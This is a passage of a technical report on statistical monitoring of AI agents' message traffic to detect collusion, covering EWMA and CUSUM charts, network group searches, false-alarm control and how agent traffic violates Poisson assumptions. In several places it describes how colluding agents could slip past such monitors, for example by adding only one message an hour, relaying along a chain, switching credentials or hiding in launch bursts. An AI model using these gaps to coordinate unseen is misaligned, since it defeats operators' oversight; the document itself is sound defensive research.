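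The exact choice of λ is usually not critical. As λ goes from 0.05 to 0.25, the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation stays between 10.2 and 11.4 observations. The choice matters more when the shift is smaller or larger than the user planned for. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the average delay is 84 observations with λ = 0.05 and 170 with λ = 0.25. For a shift of three standard deviations, the delay is 3.5 observations with λ = 0.05 and 2.3 with λ = 0.25. If the operator expects colluders to be discreet, a small λ is better because it roughly halves the very long delay for subtle collusion and adds only about an hour for blatant collusion.

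L has to change with λ to keep the same in-control ARL. For one false alarm per 500 observations, L is 3.09 when λ is 1, 2.81 when λ is 0.1 and 2.44 when λ is 0.03. With a small λ, each value of the EWMA is nearly the same as the one before, so the chart has fewer separate opportunities to cross the limit by chance, and the limit can be closer to the center line.

One chart in Knoth's documentation has less suitable settings. Its baseline is also 20, but with λ = 0.27 and L = 3.319 its upper limit is 25.9. If the mean rose to 25, the expected EWMA would stay below that limit, and an alarm would depend on a run of high counts.

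To detect large jumps quickly as well, an operator can add a Shewhart limit to the EWMA chart, so that either can give an alarm. Lucas and Saccucci suggest placing this limit 4 to 4.5 standard deviations from the baseline, further out than usual, to avoid many extra false alarms. In the example, a limit at four standard deviations would give an alarm at 38 messages. Counts that high would occur by chance about once in 4,600 hours, but if traffic doubled to 40 messages an hour, nearly two-thirds of hourly counts would reach the limit. Because it adds so few false alarms, the limit seems a worthwhile precaution against a group of agents that suddenly starts sending each other large numbers of messages.

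Lucas and Saccucci describe the opposite precaution for processes with faulty measurements. A single observation beyond four standard deviations does not enter the average, and the chart gives an alarm only if the next observation is also that extreme. This would prevent false alarms when a logging fault duplicates an hour of messages. But it would also miss a real burst of planning that lasted less than an hour, so operators should probably fix the log instead.

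Researchers have proposed many charts with memory that are more complicated than the standard EWMA chart, but they are probably not worth the effort. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) re-examined several of them. Some add rules that signal an alarm when, for example, two of the last three values are beyond a tighter limit. In one comparison at λ = 0.1, with 100 million simulated runs, the standard EWMA chart had the shortest delays. A standard EWMA chart with a slightly smaller λ also detected every shift considered faster than another set of charts that combined four such rules, which earlier work had reported to outperform the alternatives.

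### The CUSUM chart

The main alternative to an EWMA chart is Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart. It adds up how far each count exceeds a reference value, k, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

The chart gives an alarm when C reaches a threshold, h. The reference value should lie between the baseline mean and the shifted mean, so that the total tends to fall before the change and rise after it. For Poisson counts, the best value is (μ1 − μ0)/log(μ1/μ0), using natural logarithms, which is 5/0.223 = 22.4 in the example. Ignoring resets, the total then falls by an average of 2.4 messages an hour while the mean is 20 and rises by an average of 2.6 an hour once the mean is 25.

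This reference value comes from the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a count is with the shifted mean than with the baseline mean. For a Poisson count x, the logarithm of this ratio is x log(μ1/μ0) − (μ1 − μ0), or 0.223x − 5 in the example, where the mean shifts from 20 to 25. A count of 30 is evidence of a change because it is about 5.4 times as probable with the shifted mean, while a count of 20 is evidence against one because it is only 0.58 times as probable. Adding the logarithms from successive hours and dividing the sum by 0.223 gives the CUSUM in messages.

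An approximate calculation suggests that an h of about 18 would give one false alarm per 370 hours. With the invented counts in the table, C is 0 after the fourth hour, 4.6 after the fifth, 17.2 after the eleventh and 24.8 after the twelfth. The CUSUM chart therefore gives its alarm in the twelfth hour, the same hour as the EWMA chart.

Lucas and Saccucci compared EWMA and CUSUM charts over a wide range of settings and found little practical difference. The table below gives some of their average delays for normally distributed data. The EWMA chart has λ = 0.133. The EWMA and CUSUM charts each give one false alarm per 465 observations, and the Shewhart chart gives one per 500. The second column converts each shift into messages an hour, assuming a baseline of 20.

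| Shift in standard deviations | Extra messages an hour in the example | Shewhart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 374 | 116 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 201 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 54.6 | 10.1 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 13.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 17.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The EWMA chart is slightly faster than the CUSUM chart for small shifts, and the Shewhart chart becomes faster than both somewhere between two and three standard deviations. The CUSUM chart has an advantage when the change follows a quiet spell, because its reset to zero limits how much that spell can delay detection. If the EWMA is close to its lower limit when the mean rises by one standard deviation, its average delay increases from 10.1 observations to 13.3.

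Since the two charts perform similarly, Lucas and Saccucci suggest choosing between them on other grounds. For message counts, an advantage of the EWMA is that its value estimates recent traffic in messages an hour, which is easy to explain to whoever responds to an alarm. A CUSUM may be more convenient on quiet channels, where the operator can chart the time between messages instead of counting them. *CUSUM Design for Detection of Event-rate Increases for a Poisson Process* (Bourke, 2021) tabulates k and h for that purpose, covering ten in-control ARLs and nine sizes of shift.

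### How fast any chart can be

A better chart could reduce the delay only so far, because each hour's count contains a limited amount of evidence. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, established how fast detection can be when false alarms are rare. For a given in-control ARL, the shortest possible delay is roughly

log(in-control ARL) / information per interval

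The information per interval is the average log-likelihood ratio after the change. For Poisson counts it is μ1 log(μ1/μ0) − (μ1 − μ0). The delay here is a worst-case average, which assumes the change comes at the least favourable time, after the least favourable sequence of earlier counts.

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains the argument behind the formula. Suppose the operator starts a new test every hour. Each test adds up the log-likelihood ratios from its first hour onwards and gives an alarm if the total reaches the logarithm of the required ARL, which is log 370, or 5.91, for an ARL of 370 hours. If nothing has changed, each test has at most a 1 in 370 chance of ever giving an alarm, and Lorden proved that this makes the first alarm from any of the tests take at least 370 hours on average. If the mean has risen, the total in a test that starts at the change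 grows each hour by the information per interval, on average. The delay is the threshold divided by this growth.

Running all these tests together is the same as running one CUSUM chart, because the CUSUM is always the largest of their totals. Lorden also proved that, to a first approximation, no other method can have a shorter worst-case delay as the required ARL becomes very large. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM chart is exactly optimal by this standard for any in-control ARL, if the operator knows both means and the counts are independent. The EWMA chart's shorter delays in the table do not contradict this, because they are not worst-case delays.

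For a rise from 20 to 25 messages, the information per hour is 25 × 0.2231 − 5 = 0.579. With an in-control ARL of 370 hours, the formula gives a delay of 5.91/0.579, or about 10 hours. For a rise to 21, the information is only 0.0246 per hour, and the delay is about 240 hours, or ten days. For small rises the information is approximately (μ1 − μ0)²/(2μ0), so halving the extra messages roughly quadruples the calculated delay. The false alarm rate has much less effect, because the formula contains only the logarithm of the ARL. Doubling the ARL from 370 to 740 hours adds 1.2 hours to the delay for a rise to 25.

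These first-order figures tend to be too high at ordinary settings, especially for small rises. With the same rate of false alarms, the Shewhart chart detects a rise to 21 in 181 hours on average, under the supposed minimum of 240, even though it is far from optimal for small rises. The formula also gives inconsistent results for different counting intervals. If the operator counts the same traffic by the minute and still accepts one false alarm per 370 hours, the calculated delay for a rise to 25 increases from 10 hours to 17, even though the minute counts contain all the information in the hourly ones.

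The reason is that the threshold in Lorden's argument is higher than necessary. It guarantees an ARL of at least 370 hours, but the actual ARL in the example would probably be around 2,000 hours. The threshold is 26.5 messages, but about 18 would be enough for one false alarm per 370 hours. The excess matters less as the required ARL grows, so the formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare.

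A closer approximation treats the CUSUM as a continuous random walk. If I is the information per interval and a is the number for which (eᵃ − a − 1)/I equals the in-control ARL, the delay is (a − 1 + e⁻ᵃ)/I. For an in-control ARL of 370 hours, this gives a delay of between 7 and 8 hours for a rise to 25 and about 65 hours for a rise to 21.

Lucas and Saccucci's CUSUM chart can be used to check both estimates of the delay. The chart uses one sum to detect rises and another to detect falls, and each alone would give a false alarm every 930 observations. For a shift of one standard deviation, the information is 0.5 per observation. The first-order formula then gives a delay of 13.7 observations and the closer approximation gives 10.3, compared with 10.4 in their table.

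A better chart of the same counts could therefore detect a rise of five messages an hour at most an hour or two sooner than the EWMA chart in the example. For a rise of one message an hour, even the best chart would need nearly three days on average, and the baseline would have to stay stable to within a fraction of a message an hour throughout. Colluders who can plan with one extra message an hour would have plenty of time to finish before an alarm.

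The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is optimal under a different definition of the best chart, which applies when covert coordination begins after months of monitoring, during which the operator has investigated several false alarms and restarted the chart each time. The procedure combines the evidence for every possible starting time of the change instead of using only the strongest. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, compared it with the CUSUM chart for normally distributed data and found a significant difference only for small changes.

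An operator also won't know in advance how many extra messages colluders will send. A CUSUM chart designed for a rise to 25 still detects other rises, but it is not optimal for them. Lorden analysed a version that recalculates the likelihood ratio at every step, using whichever shifted mean best fits the recent counts. To a first approximation, it detects a rise of any size as quickly as a chart designed for that rise, but it requires more computation. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe simpler versions that Lorden and Moshe Pollak proposed in 2005 and 2008. These estimate the shifted mean from earlier counts and use the estimate to assess the next count.

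## Finding an unknown group within a network

An operator is also unlikely to know which agents will collude. Suppose a system has 100 agents, and each sends every other agent an average of 0.2 messages an hour. The 9,900 ordered pairs of sender and recipient then average 1,980 messages an hour in total. Six of the agents begin to collude and send each other twice as many messages as before, so the average total for the 30 ordered pairs within their group rises from 6 messages an hour to 12. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the group's total rises by 2.4 standard deviations, which a chart of that total would detect within a few hours. The same increase raises the system total by only 0.13 standard deviations, which even an EWMA chart would take several days to detect.

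The operator could chart every possible group of six, but 100 agents form about 1.2 billion such groups. The operator also doesn't know how many agents are colluding, and there are about 17 trillion possible groups of ten. False alarms are an obstacle as well as computing power. If each chart for a group of six gave one false alarm per 370 hours, the charts together would give more than three million an hour, although many of these would come from overlapping groups.

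### Searching around each actor

Sparks and Wilson avoid the exhaustive search by building one candidate group around each actor, their term for a member of the network. Their procedure repeats these steps in every period:

1. Smooth the message count of each ordered pair with an EWMA, using a λ of 0.075 and the version that cannot fall below the expected count.
2. For each actor, collect everyone whose smoothed traffic to or from that actor is well above its expected level. These contacts, with the actor at the center, are the candidate group.
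3. Add up the smoothed counts of all the pairs within the group.
4. Take the square root of this sum and subtract the square root of the expected sum.
5. Give an alarm if the difference exceeds the limit for a group of that size.

With 100 actors, there are at most 100 candidate groups to check. The search works best if at least one colluder is in frequent contact with most of the other colluders. If six colluders pass messages along a chain, each is in frequent contact with at most two others, so no candidate group contains all six.

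The square roots let the same limit work for quiet and busy groups. A Poisson count with a mean of 4 has a standard deviation of 2, so it is typically between 2 and 6. A count with a mean of 100 is typically between 90 and 110. These ranges are 4 and 20 messages wide, but after taking square roots, both are about 1 wide (1.4 to 2.4 and 9.5 to 10.5).

The standard EWMA formula does not give the right control limit, because the search selects groups whose counts are already high. The busiest of 100 candidate groups will look unusual even when nothing has changed. Sparks and Wilson instead simulate networks without outbreaks and adjust the limits until the whole search gives about one false alarm per 100 periods.

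Some groups have a leader who is in contact with every member, while the members hardly communicate with each other. A total over all pairs in such a group would include many whose traffic has not changed. Sparks and Wilson's leader chart treats each actor in turn as the leader and picks out the contacts with whom that actor's traffic is unusually high. It then adds the traffic between those contacts only where it is also unusually high. For an outbreak that involves everyone, Sparks and Wilson chart the smoothed total for the whole network. They suggest running the charts together because the size of the group is seldom known in advance, though the operator would then need higher limits to keep the same overall rate of false alarms.

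Another version lets each pair have a different expected count. It divides each group's total by a factor based on the limit, so that the alarm threshold is always about 1. Sparks and Wilson tested this form of the leader chart on networks with no outbreak, whose size varied randomly between 100 and 350 actors from one period to the next. After small adjustments to the threshold, false alarms came every 99 to 104 periods on average, close to the target of 100. This result is encouraging for systems that start and stop agents all the time. However, the simulation used a known formula for each pair's expected count, and a real operator would have to estimate thousands of these counts.

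### How quickly the search finds a group

Sparks and Wilson tested the charts on simulated networks of 100 actors, drawing the message counts independently from a Poisson distribution with the same mean for every pair. After 100 normal periods, they raised the traffic within a hidden group of 6 to 10 actors and recorded the time to an alarm, repeating this 10,000 times for each setting. The table shows the average delay, in periods, when the traffic within the group doubled. For the group chart, it shows the result from the best setting they tried in each case.

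| Actors in the group | Group chart, mean 0.2 | Group chart, mean 0.4 | Group chart, mean 0.7 | Whole-network chart, mean 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.62 | 6.93 | 5.02 | not reported |
| 7 | 9.83 | 6.12 | 4.48 | 31.84 |
| 8 | 8.60 | 5.60 | 4.05 | 24.32 |
| 9 | 7.58 | 4.86 | 3.71 | 18.64 |
| 10 | 7.02 | 4.67 | 3.43 | 14.38 |

The group chart took less than a third as long as the whole-network chart to detect seven actors, and about half as long to detect ten. The leader chart took 12.90 periods to detect six actors at a mean of 0.2, slightly longer than the group chart's 11.62.

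Most of those 11.62 periods come from not knowing who is in the group. If the operator had known, an EWMA chart of the group's total with the same λ and a limit three standard deviations above the baseline would have taken about four periods. The delay also depends heavily on how much the colluders' traffic rises. When the traffic of six actors rose by half instead of doubling, the group chart took 39.75 periods, and when it tripled, 4.70.

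These delays come with a false alarm about every 100 periods. With hourly counts, that is one every four days, compared with one every 15 days for a chart with an in-control ARL of 370 hours.

The results are also sensitive to the entry threshold, which determines how busy a contact must be to join a candidate group. If the threshold is too low, the group fills up with innocent actors, and if it is too high, it leaves out colluders. For six actors whose mean message count per pair doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, the delay was 57.65 periods with a threshold of 0.15, 16.08 with 0.4, 11.62 with 0.6 and 12.64 with 0.7. The best of these thresholds, 0.6, seems inconsistent with the published formula, which compares the threshold with the difference between the square roots of the smoothed and expected counts. Under that formula, a pair would need a smoothed count of 1.10 to join, which it would almost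 never reach with a mean of 0.4. The simulations may have used a differently scaled score, so an operator should find a threshold by simulation instead of copying 0.6.

In another set of simulations, only the links around a leader and a few others became busier. The leader chart was clearly better at detecting small rises. For a group of six at a mean of 0.2, it took 49.48 periods to detect a 50% rise, compared with 72.00 for the group chart. But when traffic doubled from 0.4 in a group of six, the group chart was faster, taking 9.03 periods compared with 9.99 for the leader chart. The figures therefore don't fully support Sparks and Wilson's conclusion that the leader chart was better throughout.

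Sparks and Wilson then ask whether the group chart is fast enough to help prevent a crime. They assume that the members of a group call each other at least 0.5 times a day while they plan it, that this is at least double their usual rate, and that the police need an alarm within seven days on average. At means of 0.4 and 0.7 calls a day, the chart meets this requirement for every group size they tried. The slowest average is 6.93 days, for a group of six at a mean of 0.4. With an average so close to the deadline, many individual alarms would come too late. For temporary changes, Woodall and colleagues recommend measuring the probability of detecting the change while it lasts, which would suit this purpose better.

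At a mean of 0.2, Sparks and Wilson's results do not support their statement that only groups of eight or more meet the test. After a doubling, the chart takes 8.60 days to detect a group of eight and 7.02 days to detect a group of ten. A doubling also gives only 0.4 calls a day, less than the 0.5 they assume a group needs. Interpolating between their results suggests that the chart would detect a rise to 0.5 in just under seven days for a group of six and about four and a half days for a group of ten, so every size would pass.

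None of the simulated actors was an AI agent. Their message counts were independent random numbers, whereas a real agent often writes because another agent has just written to it. Every pair had the same mean, but most real agents communicate mainly with a few partners. The simulations also included no innocent reason for a group to become busier. If an operator assigned six agents to a new project, the chart would flag them as readily as six colluders. Sparks and Wilson report how long an alarm took but not how often the flagged group contained the right actors.

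Their real-world example, the votes of US senators, is even further from collusion. For each two-year Congress, they counted how often each pair of senators voted the same way. They estimated the expected number from the senators' parties and the size of the majority, then charted how often Republicans and Democrats voted together. Agreement between the parties was unusually high from 1957 to 1987 and unusually low from about 1993, which fits other research on polarization. The example used votes rather than messages, and the groups were the two parties, known in advance, so it did not test the search for an unknown group. It also cannot show how reliable the alarms were because, as Woodall and colleagues note, one rarely knows in a case study whether a detection is a false alarm.

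### Other ways to monitor a network

*Monitoring dynamic networks* (Yu, Zwetsloot and colleagues, 2019) compared 15 monitoring methods on simulated networks with 40 or 100 members. Sparks and Wilson's search was not among them. Twelve of the methods were EWMA charts of a summary of the whole network, such as the average number of links per member. No method was best for every type of change, and none did well when traffic doubled within a fifth of the network. The best at detecting this change was the chart of average links, which is also the closest to a chart of total messages. It detected the change within 50 periods in more than 60% of runs with 40 members and more than 90% of runs with 100.

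Six colluders among 100 agents would be much harder to detect. They would raise the expected total by about 0.13 standard deviations, whereas doubling the traffic within a fifth of the network raised it by about 0.45 with 40 members and about 0.76 with 100. Yu and colleagues recommend charting whole-network summaries only for changes that affect more than half of the network.

One of the methods, which Wilson had developed with other colleagues, divides the network into communities and uses separate Shewhart charts for the traffic within and between them. It was the only method that performed adequately when traffic rose within a community making up a tenth of the network. It might suit an operator who already knows which agents work together. Colluders from several teams would be harder to detect, because their extra messages would fall on several charts.

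Most of the 15 methods also gave many false alarms when half of the links carried over from one period to the next. Between 20% and 50% of runs in which nothing had changed produced an alarm within 50 periods. Links between agents that work together for hours would carry over in much the same way.

Earlier researchers had looked for small groups in email and telephone records. In 2005 Priebe and colleagues scanned the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Their method counts the links within two steps of each address and scores the address by how unusual the count is compared with the previous 20 periods. It then tracks the highest score in the network. Woodall and colleagues expected this to detect only very large changes quickly, because an address can become far busier than usual without its score becoming the highest. The method did poorly in simulations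 by Yu and colleagues, who attribute this partly to its moving baseline.

*Bayesian anomaly detection methods for social networks* (Heard, Weston and colleagues, 2010) describes a two-stage method. The first stage tests each pair or individual for unusual activity, and the second examines the small network around those flagged. One example used simulated telephone records for 400 phones over ten days, in which a group's behavior changed on day 8. The total number of calls showed nothing unusual until the end of day 9, but tests on individual phones flagged eight phones at the start of day 8. All eight were on a list of suspects that other researchers had drawn up using the full ten days of data.

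Two patterns in the same records are warnings for anyone monitoring agents. First, the flagged phones had together averaged more than eight calls a day, but they made only one on the sixth day and two on the seventh, then 30 on the eighth. Sparks and Wilson designed their smoothing to withstand this kind of quiet spell before an outbreak. Second, six of the eight phones belonged to only three people, who had each switched phones shortly before the event. An agent that obtained new credentials would likewise appear as a new sender with no history. The tests missed the phone of the group's leader, but Heard and colleagues found it afterwards because it was most often in contact with the flagged phones.

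Woodall and colleagues expect that searching directly for unusual groups will work better than flagging individuals first, because the unusual individuals may not form an unusual network. Sparks and Wilson's procedure is closer to a direct search, but its candidate groups still depend on individual pairs being busy enough to pass the entry threshold.

*Monitoring binary networks for anomalous communication patterns based on the structural statistics* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a chart that tracks the structure of a network, regardless of who is communicating. This multivariate chart combines counts of features such as links, pairs in contact in both directions, and triangles of three connected members. At Enron, 17 executives exchanged emails in one normal week of 2001 and 21 in another. Only 13 were active in both weeks, but the pattern was similar. Such a chart should therefore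 give fewer false alarms when work passes routinely from one team of agents to another. But it could miss colluders whose messages form the same pattern as an ordinary team's.

### False alarms across many charts

If the operator ignores the direction of messages, 100 agents form 4,950 pairs. If each pair had its own chart, with one false alarm per 370 hours, the charts would together give 4,950/370, or about 13, false alarms an hour. Heard and colleagues' method has a similar problem. It flags a pair when activity as extreme as that observed would have a probability below 5%, and Woodall and colleagues point out that this will falsely flag many pairs in a large network. With 4,950 pairs, it could falsely flag up to about 250 in every period.

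To limit the whole system to one false alarm per 370 hours, the operator would have to set each chart to give one per 4,950 × 370 hours, or about 209 years. This lengthens the detection delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) gives the same first-order formula as Lorden, in which the delay grows only with the logarithm of the ARL. For a pair whose traffic rises from 20 to 25 messages an hour, the delay increases from about 10 hours (5.91/0.579) to about 25 (14.42/0.579). The closer approximation for a CUSUM chart gives an increase from 7–8 hours to about 22.

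Charts of pairs are good at finding a few agents that suddenly communicate a lot, while Sparks and Wilson's search is better for larger groups that exchange only a few extra messages per pair. In the earlier example of three colluders among 40 agents, the traffic of each colluding ordered pair rose from 0.26 to 5.3 messages an hour. Even with limits strict enough to chart all 1,560 ordered pairs, the first-order delay for one of these pairs is about 1.2 hours, compared with 5.4 hours for a single chart of the system total. But if a pair's traffic only doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 messages per period, as in Sparks and Wilson's simulations, each period contains very little evidence. With 9,900 ordered pairs and one false alarm per 100 periods overall, the first-order delay would be about 180 periods.

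Very strict limits also require the operator to predict how often extreme counts will occur. A month of logs contains almost no information about a count that should occur once in 209 years, so the operator has to assume that the counts follow a Poisson distribution. Woodall and colleagues report that counts in social networks typically have heavier tails than the Poisson allows, which would make the real false alarm rate higher than the calculated one. They also warn that practitioners should not expect an exact in-control ARL even from a single chart, because there is never enough baseline data.

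An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged pairs that have not really changed. Woodall and colleagues recommend this measure when many charts run at once. It allows more false alarms when there are more true ones. But Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that it conflicts with the usual way of running control charts. Any chart with a finite in-control ARL eventually gives an alarm even if nothing changes. If the operator stops to investigate then, every flagged pair is a false discovery, so the worst-case rate is 100% however long the ARL is.

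Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the false discovery rate relative to the expected monitoring time. An operator who expects to monitor for 1,000 hours and will accept a rate of 10% would set the limit at 0.1/1,000, or 0.0001 per hour. This limit also guarantees an average of at least 10,000 hours before the first false alarm if nothing ever changes.

One of their procedures ranks the pairs by strength of evidence and requires less evidence from each when more pairs look suspicious. This could help to detect four colluding agents, who form six pairs. If all six look suspicious, each needs only a sixth of the evidence that a single pair would need. By the first-order formula, rises from 20 to 25 messages an hour would be detected about three hours sooner. The procedure does not require the pairs to be independent, which is useful because an announcement to a whole team raises many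 pair counts at once. Identifying which pairs have changed can still take longer than detecting that something has changed somewhere.

### What share of alarms would be real

The number of false alarms does not by itself tell the operator how seriously to take an alarm. That also depends on how often agents collude, which nobody has measured for deployed systems. Bayes' rule combines the two. Let p be the probability that agents collude in a given week, s the probability of an alarm in a week with collusion, and f the probability of an alarm in a week without it. If there is an alarm, the probability that agents are colluding is

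sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose that agents collude in 1% of weeks and that the system gives an alarm in 80% of those weeks. If false alarms come every 370 hours on average, the probability of at least one in a 168-hour week is about 36%. Agents would then be colluding in 0.008/(0.008 + 0.361), or 2.2%, of the weeks with an alarm. The operator would investigate about 46 weeks with alarms for each one with collusion.

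The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions, keeping s at 80%.

| Average time between false alarms | Collusion in 0.1% of weeks | Collusion in 1% of weeks | Collusion in 10% of weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 hours | 0.2% | 2.2% | 20% |
| 3,700 hours | 1.8% | 15% | 67% |
| 37,000 hours | 15% | 64% | 95% |

By the first-order formula, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about four hours to the delay in detecting a rise from 20 to 25 messages an hour. An operator who can wait that long should probably choose a much longer in-control ARL than the 370 intervals of a traditional control chart, if the counts are predictable enough for the calculated limit to be right.

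A low share of real alarms may be acceptable if every alarm is easy to check. One false alarm per 370 hours is about two a month. If an alarm identifies a group of six agents, the operator can read that group's recent messages instead of everyone's. Thirteen false alarms an hour would add up to more than 2,000 a week whether or not any agents were colluding, so an alarm would be almost no evidence of collusion. Heard and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold that flags as many members of the network as investigators can follow up.

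## Why agent traffic breaks the chart's assumptions

The delays and false alarm rates calculated so far rest on four assumptions: that the operator knows the baseline mean and it stays the same, that each count is independent of the one before, that the counts vary as much as a Poisson distribution predicts, and that the traffic continues for much longer than the chart needs to detect a change. Ordinary agent traffic can violate all four without any collusion.

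Few published measurements count messages between agents. Most count requests to a model, public posts or proposed changes to software. These measurements are good evidence of when agents are active and how bursty their activity is, but an operator should not copy the figures into a chart of messages.

### When the mean moves

Launching a batch of agents immediately raises the message count. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) describes an extreme case on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. On 9 February, 73,750 agents posted for the first time, and daily posts peaked at 371,221. After mid-February, daily posts fell to the low tens of thousands.

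Dividing the count by the number of running agents removes much of such a jump. But agents that have just started a joint task must first split up the work, so they probably send more messages each than they do later. A chart of messages per agent would then give false alarms at many launches, and colluders who planned in the first hour would be hard to distinguish from the other agents. Comparing each new team with earlier teams of the same age, as for first contacts, avoids the false alarms. But it requires records of many similar launches, and if agents in those earlier teams also colluded, their messages are part of the baseline.

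Traffic also follows the working day. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.7 million model requests from two weeks on a large platform for agents. On weekday nights, requests arrived at 17.6% of the daytime rate. Suppose the channel averaging 20 messages an hour had the same pattern over a 12-hour day and a 12-hour night. The mean would be 34 by day and 6 by night. An EWMA with λ = 0.1 would swing between about 12 and 28, crossing the upper limit of 22.8 every day and the lower limit of 17.2 every night. If colluders doubled the night traffic from 6 to 12 messages an hour, the average would still fall each night, but more slowly.

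The effect of weekends depends on the agent. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) tracks pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub. From May to October 2026, six coding agents together opened 2.3% fewer pull requests per day on weekends than on weekdays. The Copilot agent opened 22% fewer, while Claude Code opened 0.9% more. If the mean in the example fell by 22% at midnight on Friday, the chart would give a false alarm for low traffic by mid-morning on Saturday. By Monday the average would be so low that, if traffic rose to 25 messages an hour, the average's expected value would take 14 hours instead of eight to cross the upper limit.

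The usual way to handle such cycles is a regression baseline, which predicts each count from the time of day, the day of the week and the number of agents running. The chart then plots how far each count is from its prediction, in standard deviations. The operator now has to estimate many means instead of one. With four weeks of logs and a separate mean for each of the 168 hours in a week, each mean is estimated from only four counts. The estimation error adds a quarter to the variance, so a limit of L = 2.7 works like one of 2.4 and false alarms are about twice as frequent. A model with 24 hourly effects and one weekend effect almost avoids this problem because it has far fewer parameters to estimate, but its predictions are wrong if weekends have a different daily pattern.

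A pattern fitted to the whole system may not suit charts of single agents. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), the 20 most active agents in an early Moltbook sample all favoured certain hours, which differed a lot from agent to agent. Several concentrated their activity within two to six hours of the day. Dividing tasks by how they start is more useful. Zheng and colleagues found that tasks started by users followed the working day, while tasks that began automatically, 35.8% of the total, were spread more evenly. An operator who can separate the two could monitor the automatic tasks with a simpler baseline.

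Automatic activity often follows a schedule. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Form Without Function* how Moltbook agents that run on the open-source software OpenClaw wake up at regular intervals, 30 minutes by default, and work through a checklist. Suppose 40 agents check in every four hours and each sends two messages. If they all check in together, the hourly counts repeat the pattern 80, 0, 0, 0. The mean is still 20, but the EWMA settles into a cycle, reaching 23.3 in each busy hour and falling to 17.0 by the end of the quiet ones, so it crosses both limits every four hours. If ten agents check in each hour instead, the count is always exactly 20. This causes no false alarms, but the limits are much wider than necessary, so the chart detects a real rise later than it could.

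Moltbook seems to have been closer to the second case. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) looked for a four-hour rhythm in the site's first week and found at most a very weak one. An operator whose agents do check in together can stagger their start times, or count messages over whole check-in periods, which removes the rhythm but adds hours of waiting.

Many agents don't post on a regular schedule. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each account's posts by the average gap. This ratio is 0 for perfectly regular posting and 1 for a Poisson process. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5 and 54.8% had one above 1, meaning they posted more unevenly than a Poisson process would. Li interprets a high ratio as a sign that a human was prompting the agent, which is plausible because people could post as agents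 on the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents but attribute it to scripts that post in batches, because 26% of the gaps were shorter than a second. Both explanations may be right for different accounts.

### Bursts and replies

Suppose the 20 messages an hour arrive in batches of four, because one message always triggers three immediate replies. There are five batches an hour on average. If the batches follow a Poisson distribution, the variance of the hourly count is 4² × 5 = 80, four times the Poisson variance for 20 separate messages. This excess variance, called overdispersion, doubles the standard deviation, so a limit that the operator set at L = 2.7 is only 1.35 actual standard deviations from the baseline. By a rough calculation, the chart gives a false alarm about every 20 hours instead of every 370.

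More generally, the variance is the Poisson variance multiplied by the ratio of the average squared batch size to the average batch size. Zheng and colleagues' totals give an average of about eight requests per task, and at least 99% of tasks finished within 25 minutes. If the tasks began independently at a steady rate, the variance of the hourly number of requests would be at least eight times the Poisson variance, and higher still because some tasks are much larger than others.

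Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems*, measured bursts in the requests that teams of four agents sent to a shared model. They ran the teams 500 times in each of three arrangements. When the agents took turns, no requests came within 50 milliseconds of each other. When one agent proposed an answer and the others reviewed it simultaneously, 55% of the gaps between requests were shorter than 50 milliseconds. When every agent wrote to every other, 12 messages went out together in each round, and 38% of the gaps were under 50 milliseconds.

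The Poisson model failed in all three arrangements, but not always because of bursts. The agents that took turns sent requests at more regular intervals than a Poisson process would. If a channel worked like this without pause, the variance of its counts would be only about a tenth of the Poisson variance. A chart with Poisson limits would give almost no false alarms, but after a rise from 20 to 25 messages an hour, the expected EWMA would take eight hours to cross the limit, compared with two hours for the correct limit.

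An operator therefore has to measure the variance before adjusting the limits. Lamagna and colleagues used only one framework, one small model and one kind of task. In Zheng and colleagues' data, only 0.225% of the pairs of requests that branched from the same point in a workflow overlapped in time, which suggests that simultaneous requests may be rarer in ordinary use.

The standard way to handle overdispersion is to replace the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which has a second parameter for the extra variance. If the variance is four times the Poisson value, the upper limit rises from 22.8 to 25.5. False alarms return to roughly one per 370 hours, but a rise to 25 no longer takes the expected EWMA over the limit, and the average detection delay grows from about eight hours to about a day. The operator also has to estimate the variance, and with 80 hours of counts the estimated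 standard deviation is typically wrong by 8% or more. An 8% underestimate would shorten the average time between false alarms from 370 hours to about 220, and an 8% overestimate would lengthen it to about 650.

Replies can also make counts in neighboring intervals correlated. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that half of the first comments on Moltbook posts arrived within 55 seconds, and Eziz found that replies to comments there typically came within seconds or not at all. Such a burst falls almost entirely within one hour, so it mainly adds to the variance of hourly counts. If the operator counts by the second, the burst spreads over many intervals and makes their counts correlated. Correlation between hourly counts is more likely to come from jobs that keep a group of agents busy for several hours.

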